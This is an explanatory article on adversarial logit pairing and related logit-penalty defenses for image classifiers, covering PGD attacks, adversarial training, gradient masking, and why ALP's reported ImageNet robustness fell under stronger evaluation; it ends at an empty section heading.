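# Adversarial logit pairing and its collapse under stronger evaluation

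## How image classifiers are attacked and how a defense is scored

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains an image classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change its label. It adds a penalty when the classifier's raw output scores for a picture and an attacked copy of it differ. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), of Google Brain, introduced the method in March in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They reported that it raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. In July, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran a longer attack of the same kind on a model the Google group had released and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%.

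A figure like 27.9% is always measured against one set of attacks with particular settings, and much of the dispute over ALP is about those settings.

### Logits and loss

A classifier takes in pixel values and computes one number per class, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. These raw numbers are the *logits*, $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

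$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking, and so the predicted label, but raises the top probability to about 87%.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, usually *cross-entropy*. For a single image, this is $-\ln p_y$, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class $y$. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ and adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed, computes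 the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the image to raise the loss.

The attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label. The label jumps from one class to another and has no gradient to follow, so the attacker follows the gradient of the loss to increase it instead. If the loss is a poor guide to which inputs get wrong labels, the attack can fail even though such inputs exist.

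### Projected gradient descent

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the ALP experiments the limit, $\epsilon$, caps the largest change to any single pixel value (the $L_\infty$ distance). Every pixel may change by up to this limit at once, as Carlini and Wagner explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). On ImageNet $\epsilon$ was 16/255, so each colour value could move up or down by as much as 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification that suits benchmarks, and they expect real attackers of vision systems to do something else.

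The simplest attack within the limit takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called it the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014): work out for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no attack could do better. It isn't, and so *projected gradient descent* (PGD) breaks the jump into many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs like this:

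1. Choose a random starting point at which every pixel value lies within $\epsilon$ of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, keep only its sign, and move every pixel value by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: if a pixel value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or out of the valid pixel range, clip it back to the edge.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a set number of times, then check the label.
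5. If there is computing time left, start again from another random point. The attack on that image succeeds if any of these *random restarts* succeeds.

As a formula, with $S$ for the set of permitted perturbations and $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts determine how thoroughly PGD searches, and they interact. With $\epsilon$ at 16/255 and $\alpha$ at 2/255, a pixel that starts at one edge of its range needs sixteen steps to reach the other edge, even if the gradient points the same way throughout. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so a 1,000-step attack takes a hundred times as much computation as a 10-step one, and evaluators are often tempted to stop early.

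How much the attack settings matter depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a robust network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from a single start and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This is decent evidence about the networks they examined, which they had trained either normally or on PGD examples, but it does not necessarily carry over to networks trained with a different loss, such as ALP.

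### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues built their defense around the same attack. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

For each image, the inner maximum is the worst loss that any permitted perturbation $\delta_i$ can cause. The outer minimum is taken over the model's parameters, to make this worst loss small on average over the training images. If training could bring the worst loss close to zero on every image, no permitted perturbation would fool the classifier, whatever algorithm the attacker used.

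The inner maximum can't be computed exactly for a large network, so *adversarial training* approximates it with PGD. For each batch, it runs PGD against the current model and trains on the resulting images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, implies that the gradient at the true maximizer can be used to lower the outer objective. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold here, because these networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the loss still fell steadily.

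The guarantee holds only for the true maximum of the loss, which PGD may not find. A model that keeps its loss low only at the points PGD reaches may still have adversarial examples elsewhere.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A *black-box* attacker doesn't know the parameters, but definitions differ on whether the attacker can query the model. Kannan and colleagues rule out queries, so the attacker has to craft adversarial examples on another model and hope they transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), let the attacker submit images and see the labels. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues note in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that security against white-box attacks is the stronger property, because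 an attacker with full knowledge can always ignore it and do what a black-box attacker would do.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model outputs one wrong class chosen in advance, often at random or because the model considers it least likely. It lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attack has one. Targeted attacks are therefore harder, so withstanding only targeted attacks is weaker evidence for a defense, because the model may still be easy to push into one of the other 998 wrong classes.

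ImageNet papers have a good reason to use targeted attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends them because an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, which may not mean much. But this recommendation is for evaluating attacks, and the paper adds that defenders have the harder task of showing robustness to untargeted ones. Engstrom and colleagues raise this objection to ALP, whose original ImageNet results are all for targeted attacks.

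A targeted test also produces two numbers. *Adversarial accuracy* is the share of images that still get the correct label under attack, and the attacker's success rate is the share that get the target label. The two need not add up to 100%, because an image given some third label counts towards neither.

### Why a score under attack is only an upper bound

Suppose a tester runs a 10-step attack on each of 100 images. The classifier mislabels 72 of the attacked images, so its adversarial accuracy is 28%. The tester then runs a 1,000-step attack on the same 100 images and fools the classifier on 99 of them. Adversarial accuracy is now 1%, although the classifier hasn't changed. At least 27 of the 28 images that the first attack failed on had adversarial examples within the limit that it didn't find.

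Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the altered image stays within $\epsilon$ and gets the wrong label. A failed attack may mean that no such image exists, or only that the search missed it. So 28% was a correct upper bound on the classifier's robustness on those images, 1% is a tighter one, and the true figure may be zero.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turn this into a definition. Let $L(\theta)$ be the true adversarial risk, the expected loss at the worst permitted point for each image, and let $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ be the expected loss at the points that a particular attack $f$ finds. The model's *obscurity* to that attack is

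$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

which can never be negative. If each mislabelled image counts as a loss of 1, the imaginary classifier has an obscurity of at least 0.99 − 0.72 = 0.27 to the 10-step attack on those 100 images. This is where testing under attack parts ways with ordinary testing. An ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, and more images make it more precise. An estimate based on an attack is biased towards making the model look good, and more images do nothing about that.

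A defense's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used. Uesato and colleagues tested a defense that passes each image through a denoising network before classifying it. It scored 75% on ImageNet, at an $\epsilon$ of only 2/255, against adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network held up far better when they attacked it with SPSA, a method that estimates slopes by trying random changes instead of computing gradients. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on just 0.2% of images.

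The choice of attack changes measured accuracy a little even for more recent robust models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for robust ImageNet classifiers at an $\epsilon$ of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy is 2.3 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, than under 100-step PGD.

A *certified* lower bound on robustness is the share of images for which a proof shows that no permitted perturbation changes the label. True robustness lies between this bound and the accuracy under the best attack. In 2018 such proofs did not scale to ImageNet, as Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), so the ImageNet figures for ALP are only upper bounds.

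### Gradient masking

A common cause of a large gap is *gradient masking*, in which the model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help an attack find them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* applies the term to defenses that leave a model without useful gradients, and shows how to bypass them. The attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs, uses the substitute's gradients to create adversarial examples, and then uses those examples against the target.

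Masking can happen unintentionally. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step adversarial examples. With pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, it kept 73.9% accuracy against a one-step attack but only 1.5% against an iterative one. Tramèr and colleagues later found that the model's loss curved so sharply around each image that a single gradient step went in a useless direction. The model therefore did well on one-step examples even though it still had other adversarial examples nearby. One-step and multi-step attacks produced perturbations with an average cosine similarity of 0.13 on a standard model (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation) and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

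The problem persists. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defenses that pass images through a compression model. One of them withstood 400 steps of PGD even at a large $\epsilon$, but replacing the compression model's gradients with random noise gave comparable results, which suggests the gradients had been of little use to the attack.

### Where defenses stood in early 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called *obfuscated gradients*, meaning gradient masking caused by the defense's design, such as an operation with no derivative or randomness at test time. The researchers' new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

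The method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, and the other was a closely related method with much lower accuracy. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under the attacks on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon$ at 0.031 (about 8/255), which did not contradict the original claims.

Nobody had shown that adversarial training with PGD would work on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterative examples there, which took a lot of computation, and got no benefit. They suspected that much larger models might be necessary. Their attack lacked PGD's random start, though, so PGD training might still have worked. Athalye and colleagues, whose verdict on adversarial training was otherwise favourable, listed the difficulty of training at ImageNet scale as a caveat. Kannan and colleagues tested PGD training on ImageNet, using 50 graphics processors at a time for about six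 days, and proposed ALP as an improvement on this baseline.

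## The three logit losses and what minimizing them guarantees

Kannan and colleagues proposed ALP together with two methods that need less computation, clean logit pairing (CLP) and logit squeezing (LSQ). All three add a penalty on logits to an existing training loss. ALP compares the logits of an image with those of its attacked copy, CLP compares the logits of two unrelated clean images, and LSQ penalizes the size of a single image's logits. Below, $f(x)$ is the vector of logits the network computes for an image $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked copy that PGD finds against the current model.

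### Adversarial logit pairing

Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images alone. Kannan and colleagues got better results from batches that mixed clean and attacked images half and half. They call this variant *mixed-minibatch PGD* (M-PGD), and it is both the baseline for ALP and the thing ALP builds on. For a batch of $m$ images, the ALP loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+L(\theta,\tilde{x}_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\lVert f(x_i)-f(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert^2\Big]$$

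The two cross-entropy terms make up the M-PGD loss. The squared distance is the pairing penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Kannan and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 1$ for MNIST and $0.5$ for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used an $L^2$ loss for the penalty but thought other measures of distance might do as well.

Kannan and colleagues proposed the pairing penalty to supply information that adversarial training leaves out. If a photograph of a cat is perturbed until the model labels it a dog, adversarial training trains the model to label the perturbed image a cat, but gives it no information that the image is nearly identical to the original. The loss treats the perturbed image like any other picture of a cat. Kannan and colleagues hoped that adding the penalty would lead the network to compute its logits from meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and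 to ignore whatever the perturbation had exploited. They also compare the penalty to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Here the same model's outputs on clean and attacked images serve as targets for each other.

Mosbach and colleagues point out that a similar penalty existed before ALP. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) introduced it in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* to make classifiers ignore incidental features, such as image quality, that correlate with a class in the training data. They group pictures of the same object and penalize the variance of the logits within each group. For a group of two, that variance is a quarter of the squared distance between the two logit vectors. If the two pictures are an image and its attacked copy, the penalty is the same as ALP's up to a constant factor. In a later version of their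 paper, they call ALP "methodologically equivalent" to their approach.

One of their experiments bears on the cat argument. They trained a network to detect eyeglasses, using photographs that were of poorer quality when the person wore glasses. When they reversed this association in the test images, the network misclassified 65% of those images. Adding 5,000 copies of training images at altered quality made no noticeable difference. When they kept the copies and also penalized the variance between each image and its copy, the error fell to 13%. So pairing can teach a network something that the extra images alone do not.

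Results on image quality are weak evidence about attacks, though. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's copies differed from the originals in one known respect and by a random amount, whereas an attacker can change an image in any direction within the limit and will look for one where the penalty had little effect. Their paper leaves open whether a penalty of this type is an effective defense.

### The comparison with virtual adversarial training

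ALP has another close relative, which Kannan and colleagues discuss themselves. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, wanted to get more out of unlabelled images. Their method computes the model's class probabilities $p$ for a clean image and holds them fixed. It then looks for the small perturbation that changes the probabilities most, and trains the model to bring the perturbed probabilities $q$ back towards $p$. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

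$$D(p,q)=\sum_{c}p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

This method uses the model's own prediction in place of the correct label. Its main aim was to lower the error rate on ordinary test images rather than to make the model robust to attack.

Virtual adversarial training and ALP both push the whole set of predictions on a perturbed image towards those on the clean one. Virtual adversarial training uses the KL divergence, which is not symmetric, so exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives a different value. ALP uses the distance between the two logit vectors, which is the same in both directions. Virtual adversarial training also holds the clean prediction fixed, so its penalty acts directly only on the perturbed prediction, while ALP's penalty moves both.

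The other difference is that KL divergence compares probabilities and ALP compares logits. Suppose the clean logits are (4, 1, 0) and the perturbed logits are (9, 6, 5). Softmax turns both into the same probabilities, so the KL divergence is zero, but the squared distance between the logits is 75. ALP thus penalizes adding the same constant to every logit, even though this doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

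On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues found that virtual adversarial training improved on plain adversarial training, and that ALP did better still across several settings. ALP also beat the version with the KL divergence reversed. They offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. The gradients of the KL divergence can become very small, or ALP's sensitivity to shifts in the logits may help. Giving both sets of logits the same average adds no information, they concede, but it may change how training proceeds.

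### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

CLP began as a control. Kannan and colleagues wanted to know how much of ALP's effect came from the pairing loss itself and how much from pairing an image with its own attacked copy, so they tried pairing images at random. The two images in a pair usually belong to different classes. With $L^{\text{clean}}$ for the average cross-entropy on clean images, the loss is

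$$L^{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_{i+m/2})\rVert^2$$

The CLP penalty discourages a classifier from giving a cat and a truck different logits, which it must do to tell them apart. Models trained with the penalty still scored well under attack on MNIST and SVHN, which surprised the researchers enough that they proposed CLP as a method in its own right. Its best results depended on adding random Gaussian noise to the training images.

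They guessed that CLP worked by making the logits smaller, which would penalize the model for overconfidence. To test the guess they penalized the size of the logits directly and called this logit squeezing. On MNIST it did slightly better than CLP. They describe LSQ only in words. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of attacks and defenses, write it out with a general norm. With the squared length, which makes it easy to compare with the other losses, it is

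$$L^{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

LSQ resembles label smoothing, an older technique that trains the model to give the correct class a probability of, for example, 90% instead of 100%. Both discourage extreme confidence. Kannan and colleagues point out that label smoothing constrains only the probabilities, so a network can satisfy it with enormous logits as long as the differences between them are modest. LSQ prevents this by penalizing large logits directly.

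CLP and LSQ were attractive because they require less computation than adversarial training. Adversarial training with $k$ PGD steps takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training because of the extra passes. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) counts $k+1$ passes, because the network also has to train on the finished example, and gives 5 to 20 as the usual range for $k$. Standard virtual adversarial training needs only three backward passes per update. ALP adds little computation to M-PGD, which already computes the logits of both images, but it still has to run the attack.

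CLP and LSQ run no attack. The extra computation they need is small compared with the rest, and it grows with the number of classes but not with the depth of the network or the size of the images. Kannan and colleagues hoped these methods would lead to "essentially free" defenses, which people would be more likely to adopt.

### Why CLP is nearly the same as LSQ

The guess that CLP shrinks the logits can be checked with a short calculation. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the logit vectors of two images drawn independently from the training data, and let $\mu$ be the average logit vector. Then

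$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z-z'\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert z'\rVert^2-2\,\mathbb{E}[z]\cdot\mathbb{E}[z']=2\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2-\lVert\mu\rVert^2\right)=2\sum_{c}\mathrm{Var}(z_c)$$

Independence is what allows the expectation of the product to split into $\mathbb{E}[z]\cdot\mathbb{E}[z']=\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The expected CLP distance is twice the total variance of the logits, summed over the classes. LSQ penalizes

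$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2=\sum_{c}\mathrm{Var}(z_c)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

Apart from a factor of two, which $\lambda$ can absorb, the only difference is that LSQ also penalizes the average logit vector.

That difference is often unimportant. Suppose three classes are equally common and a network always gives the correct class a logit of 3 and the others 0. Every logit vector then has squared length 9. The average vector is (1, 1, 1), with squared length 3, so the total variance is 6 and the expected CLP distance is 12. Subtracting 1 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits become 2 for the correct class and −1 for the others, the average vector becomes zero, and the LSQ penalty drops to 6, which equals the total variance. CLP and LSQ really differ only if the average vector favours some classes over others, and training on balanced classes does little to encourage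 that.

In this example, all of the variance lies between classes, so CLP penalizes only the differences the classifier needs. More generally, the variance of the logits splits into a part within groups and a part between them. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use this split to explain their method, which penalizes the variance within a group of related images. ALP also penalizes within-group variance, while CLP and LSQ penalize both parts.

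The distinction mattered in one of their tests. They trained a network to tell men from women on photographs in which the men mostly wore glasses and the women mostly did not, then tested it on photographs with the pattern reversed. Penalizing the variance across pictures of the same person lowered the error from 38.5% to 24.1%. Penalizing the overall variance of the logits, as CLP in effect does, gave no improvement. The test involved a change in the photographs and no attacker, but it is a reason to doubt that CLP defends a network as ALP is meant to, by teaching it which images belong together.

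### What a low loss does and does not imply

Shrinking the logits also lowers the ALP penalty, and a small example shows how far this can go. Suppose a network with three classes computes logits of (4, 1, 0) for a clean image and (1, 3, 0) for its attacked copy. The correct class is the first one, so the attack has succeeded. With $\lambda=0.5$, compare the network's loss on this pair with the loss after dividing every logit by 10:

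| | Original logits | Logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean image | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Cross-entropy, attacked image | 2.17 | 1.14 |
| Squared pairing distance | 13 | 0.13 |
| Penalty ($\lambda=0.5$) | 6.5 | 0.065 |
| Total loss | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Label of the attacked image | second class (wrong) | second class (wrong) |

Rescaling the logits reduces the loss by three quarters, but the attack still works just as well. The ranking of the logits doesn't change, so the network gives every image the same label as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. The network only becomes less confident, with the probability of the correct class on the clean image falling from 94% to 41%.

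Nearly all of the improvement comes from the penalty. The two cross-entropies together fall only from 2.24 to 2.02, while the penalty falls by more than 6.4. Replacing the squared distance with the KL divergence used in virtual adversarial training would not help, because that divergence also falls, from 1.82 to 0.02.

The example shows that a low loss does not imply robustness, but it does not show that training finds this solution. A better solution would be for the network to compute (4, 1, 0) for the attacked image as well. The penalty would then be zero at any scale, and the total loss would be 0.13. Gradient descent could reach this solution only if the network can represent it and there is a path to it during training. When training can't make the two sets of logits agree, shrinking them can still lower the loss.

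An ALP loss below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, on an image guarantees that the network classifies the attacked copy correctly. None of the terms in the loss can be negative, so the cross-entropy on the attacked copy must also be below $\ln 2$, which means the correct class has more than half of the probability. The rescaled network's loss of 2.1 is well above this threshold. On ImageNet, a network that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, on every image. The loss can therefore fall from 6.9 to 0.69 without guaranteeing that the network classifies any attacked image correctly.

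The pairing distance can support a guarantee of its own, but only in relation to the *margin*, the gap between the correct class's logit and the next largest. To change the label, a perturbation has to close that gap. A change of length $d$ in the logit vector can alter the difference between two logits by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. So if the margin on the clean image is $g$, the label is safe as long as

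$$\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert<\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

In the example, the margin is 3, so any squared distance below 4.5 would have been safe, but the actual squared distance was 13. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the margin to 0.3 and shrinks both the safe threshold and the actual squared distance by a factor of 100, to 0.045 and 0.13. A small pairing distance is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the margin is also known, and the penalty does not account for the margin.

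Both guarantees cover only the attacked copy that training happened to compute, which need not be the worst one.

CLP and LSQ guarantee even less. Their losses depend only on the logits at the training images, or at slightly noisy versions of them. Two networks with the same logits at those points have the same loss, even if one is stable between the points and the other is full of adversarial examples. Even a very low loss therefore doesn't rule out an adversarial example close to a training image. Adding noise tests only random points near each image, while an attacker searches for points where the network fails. Either method might still produce robust networks in practice, but showing this would require evidence from attacks.

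### How far ALP is itself a form of logit squeezing

Summers and Dinneen argue that the shrinking of logits is not just a loophole in ALP but a large part of what it does. Their argument looks at how the pairing penalty changes each logit during training. For class $c$, let $z_c$ be the clean logit and $\tilde{z}_c$ the attacked one. They take the penalty as $\frac{1}{2}(z_c-\tilde{z}_c)^2$, so its gradients are

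$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_c}=z_c-\tilde{z}_c,\qquad\frac{\partial}{\partial\tilde{z}_c}=\tilde{z}_c-z_c$$

An attack normally lowers the logit of the correct class and raises those of the wrong classes. A training step that reduces the pairing loss therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong ones on the attacked image, and does the opposite on the clean image.

M-PGD already includes a cross-entropy loss on the attacked image, which pushes the attacked logits in the same direction as the pairing penalty. According to Summers and Dinneen, the cross-entropy loss is also typically about ten times larger than the penalty. The penalty's main added effect is therefore on the clean image, where it lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones. This makes the model less confident on clean images, much as LSQ or label smoothing would.

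In the example, the penalty pulls the clean logits (4, 1, 0) towards (1, 3, 0), and so towards the wrong answer. Virtual adversarial training does not pull the clean logits directly in this way, because it holds the clean prediction fixed.

They support this with a second calculation about scale. Suppose that all the logits share a factor $\gamma$, so that the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(\gamma z_c-\gamma\tilde{z}_c)^2$. Its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is

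$$\gamma\,(z_c-\tilde{z}_c)^2$$

A training step on this term moves $\gamma$ towards zero unless the two logits are equal. If the penalty were the whole loss, $\gamma=0$ would minimize it. The cross-entropy terms prevent this because they require the logits of different classes to differ.

Finally, they expand the squared distance:

$$\lVert z-\tilde{z}\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde{z}\rVert^2-2\,z\cdot\tilde{z}$$

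The two squared lengths are LSQ penalties, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image. Only the inner product $z\cdot\tilde{z}$ relates the images to each other. For the logits in the example, the full expression is 17 + 10 − 14 = 13. Summers and Dinneen give the lengths and the pairing separate weights, so that an experimenter can vary one without the other.

The expansion is correct, but ALP acts like logit squeezing (LSQ) only to the extent that the clean and attacked logits disagree. The inner product term lowers the penalty for large logits when the clean and attacked vectors point the same way. If the two vectors are equal, the three terms cancel and the penalty puts no pressure on their size, whereas LSQ would keep shrinking them. The resemblance is therefore strongest for a network that the attack still fools.

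The claim about relative size also depends on the logits. In the example, the penalty of 6.5 is about three times the two cross-entropies combined, but after the division by 10, the cross-entropies are about thirty times the penalty. The premise therefore fits a network whose logits have already become small or similar better than one early in training. The argument also assumes that the attack raises the wrong logits. An untargeted attack tends to do this, but a targeted attack has to raise only the logit of its target, and the others may rise or fall.

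The gradient argument shows which direction the penalty pushes, but not how much of ALP's measured robustness comes from that push. Summers and Dinneen attribute roughly half of ALP's improvement over adversarial training to logit regularization, based on their experiments on CIFAR-10.

### Two objections to the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues take the minimum–maximum problem of Mądry and colleagues as the standard and criticize ALP for departing from it in two ways.

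One difference is that ALP also minimizes the loss on clean images, whereas the original problem trains the model only on images chosen by the attacker. Engstrom and colleagues say this fundamentally changes the objective. Kannan and colleagues included clean images deliberately. They report that the mixture performed better than solving the original problem literally, and say that it helps maintain accuracy on clean images. Earlier work on adversarial training, including papers by Goodfellow and Kurakin, who also co-wrote the ALP paper, had also recommended mixing in clean images.

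How much weight the objection carries depends on which version of ALP is meant. The objective that Engstrom and colleagues write down is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance. It has no cross-entropy term for the attacked image, unlike the main version in the original paper. A more general formula, which both Summers and Dinneen and Wiyatno and colleagues use, makes the relation clear. Give the clean cross-entropy a weight of $\alpha$ and the attacked one a weight of $1-\alpha$, and add the pairing penalty. The main version of ALP has $\alpha=\frac{1}{2}$, up to an overall scale, and the version of Engstrom and colleagues has $\alpha=1$. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it has $\alpha=0$ and no penalty.

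At $\alpha=\frac{1}{2}$ the objection is fairly weak. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the sum of the clean and attacked losses is small, the attacked loss must be small too. The clean term changes the trade-off when the network can't do well on both images, but a low enough total still gives the same guarantee. At $\alpha=1$, no term requires the network to classify the attacked image correctly, so that image is protected only if the pairing distance is small compared with the margin.

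Without a cross-entropy loss on the attacked image, the penalty's effect on the attacked logits is no longer redundant, so Summers and Dinneen's reason for discounting it also fails. The calculation about scale still applies.

The formula that Engstrom and colleagues give does correctly describe the released model they tested, which Mosbach and colleagues note was trained on clean images with pairing, the $\alpha=1$ case. It does not describe the combination with M-PGD that the original paper mainly recommends. Later accounts do not always make this distinction. Wiyatno and colleagues, for example, print the formula with both cross-entropy terms but then repeat the objection about training on clean images as a possible reason for ALP's weakness.

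The other objection from Engstrom and colleagues is to the use of targeted attacks in training. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained and tested with targeted attacks, justifying both with the advice of Athalye and colleagues and similar observations from Kurakin and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this advice does not extend to adversarial training, where the original problem requires the perturbation that maximizes the loss for the correct class.

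This objection is the more serious of the two, because it applies for every value of $\alpha$. The perturbation that makes a German shepherd look most like a teapot may not be the one that makes it look least like a German shepherd. Training on the teapot version can lower the loss there and still leave the dog easy to mistake for a Doberman. The loss at the targeted point may be far below the true maximum, so even a perfect targeted attack would not give training the worst case that the guarantee requires. Mosbach and colleagues later retrained models with targeted and untargeted attacks and confirmed that training with untargeted attacks leads to higher accuracy under attack.

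## The original experiments and their reported robustness

A low ALP loss guarantees little about robustness, and a low CLP or LSQ loss guarantees even less, so the evidence for all three methods was experimental. Kannan and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. Under white-box attacks, ALP was more accurate than their adversarial-training baseline, M-PGD, by 3.2 percentage points on MNIST, 2.5 on SVHN and 24 on ImageNet.

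### MNIST and SVHN

For its MNIST experiments, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* used the network and attack of Mądry and colleagues. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, $\epsilon$ was 0.3, and PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 from one random starting point. The black-box test attacked the network with images made by running PGD on a second copy, which was adversarially trained from a different initialization. On SVHN, $\epsilon$ was 12/255 and PGD took 10 steps of 3/255. The network there was RevNet-9, a residual network that saves memory and so allows larger batches.

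| Dataset | Training method | White-box accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | M-PGD | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | ALP | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | LSQ | 86.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | M-PGD | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
| SVHN | ALP | 46.9% | 56.2% | 96.2% |
| SVHN | CLP | 39.1% | 55.8% | 95.5% |

ALP beat M-PGD on MNIST and SVHN against both white-box and black-box attacks, though the black-box gains were only 1.5 and 0.8 points, respectively. The penalty weight $\lambda$ needed little tuning. Any value from about 0.2 to 1 worked on MNIST, and most values from 0.5 to 1 worked on SVHN. On SVHN, weights above 2 performed about the same as plain adversarial training.

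The white-box and black-box figures in the M-PGD row for MNIST, 93.2% and 96.0%, exactly match those that Mądry and colleagues had published for their own network under the same attacks. A second table in the ALP paper gives M-PGD's clean accuracy as 98.8% instead of 98.5%, and 98.8% also matches the earlier paper. Separate training runs rarely agree this closely, so the numbers probably come from the earlier network, which trained only on attacked images. If so, the 3.2-point gain on MNIST combines the effect of the pairing penalty with the effect of adding clean images to the batches.

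ALP's gain is also smaller than the drop in accuracy a longer attack can cause. On Mądry and colleagues' network, going from this setting to 100 steps and 20 restarts lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. The extra steps alone lowered it by 1.4 points and the extra restarts alone by 2.8. Kannan's group used only the mildest setting, so their MNIST result doesn't show whether ALP would keep its lead under the harshest.

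### The cheap methods and the effect of noise

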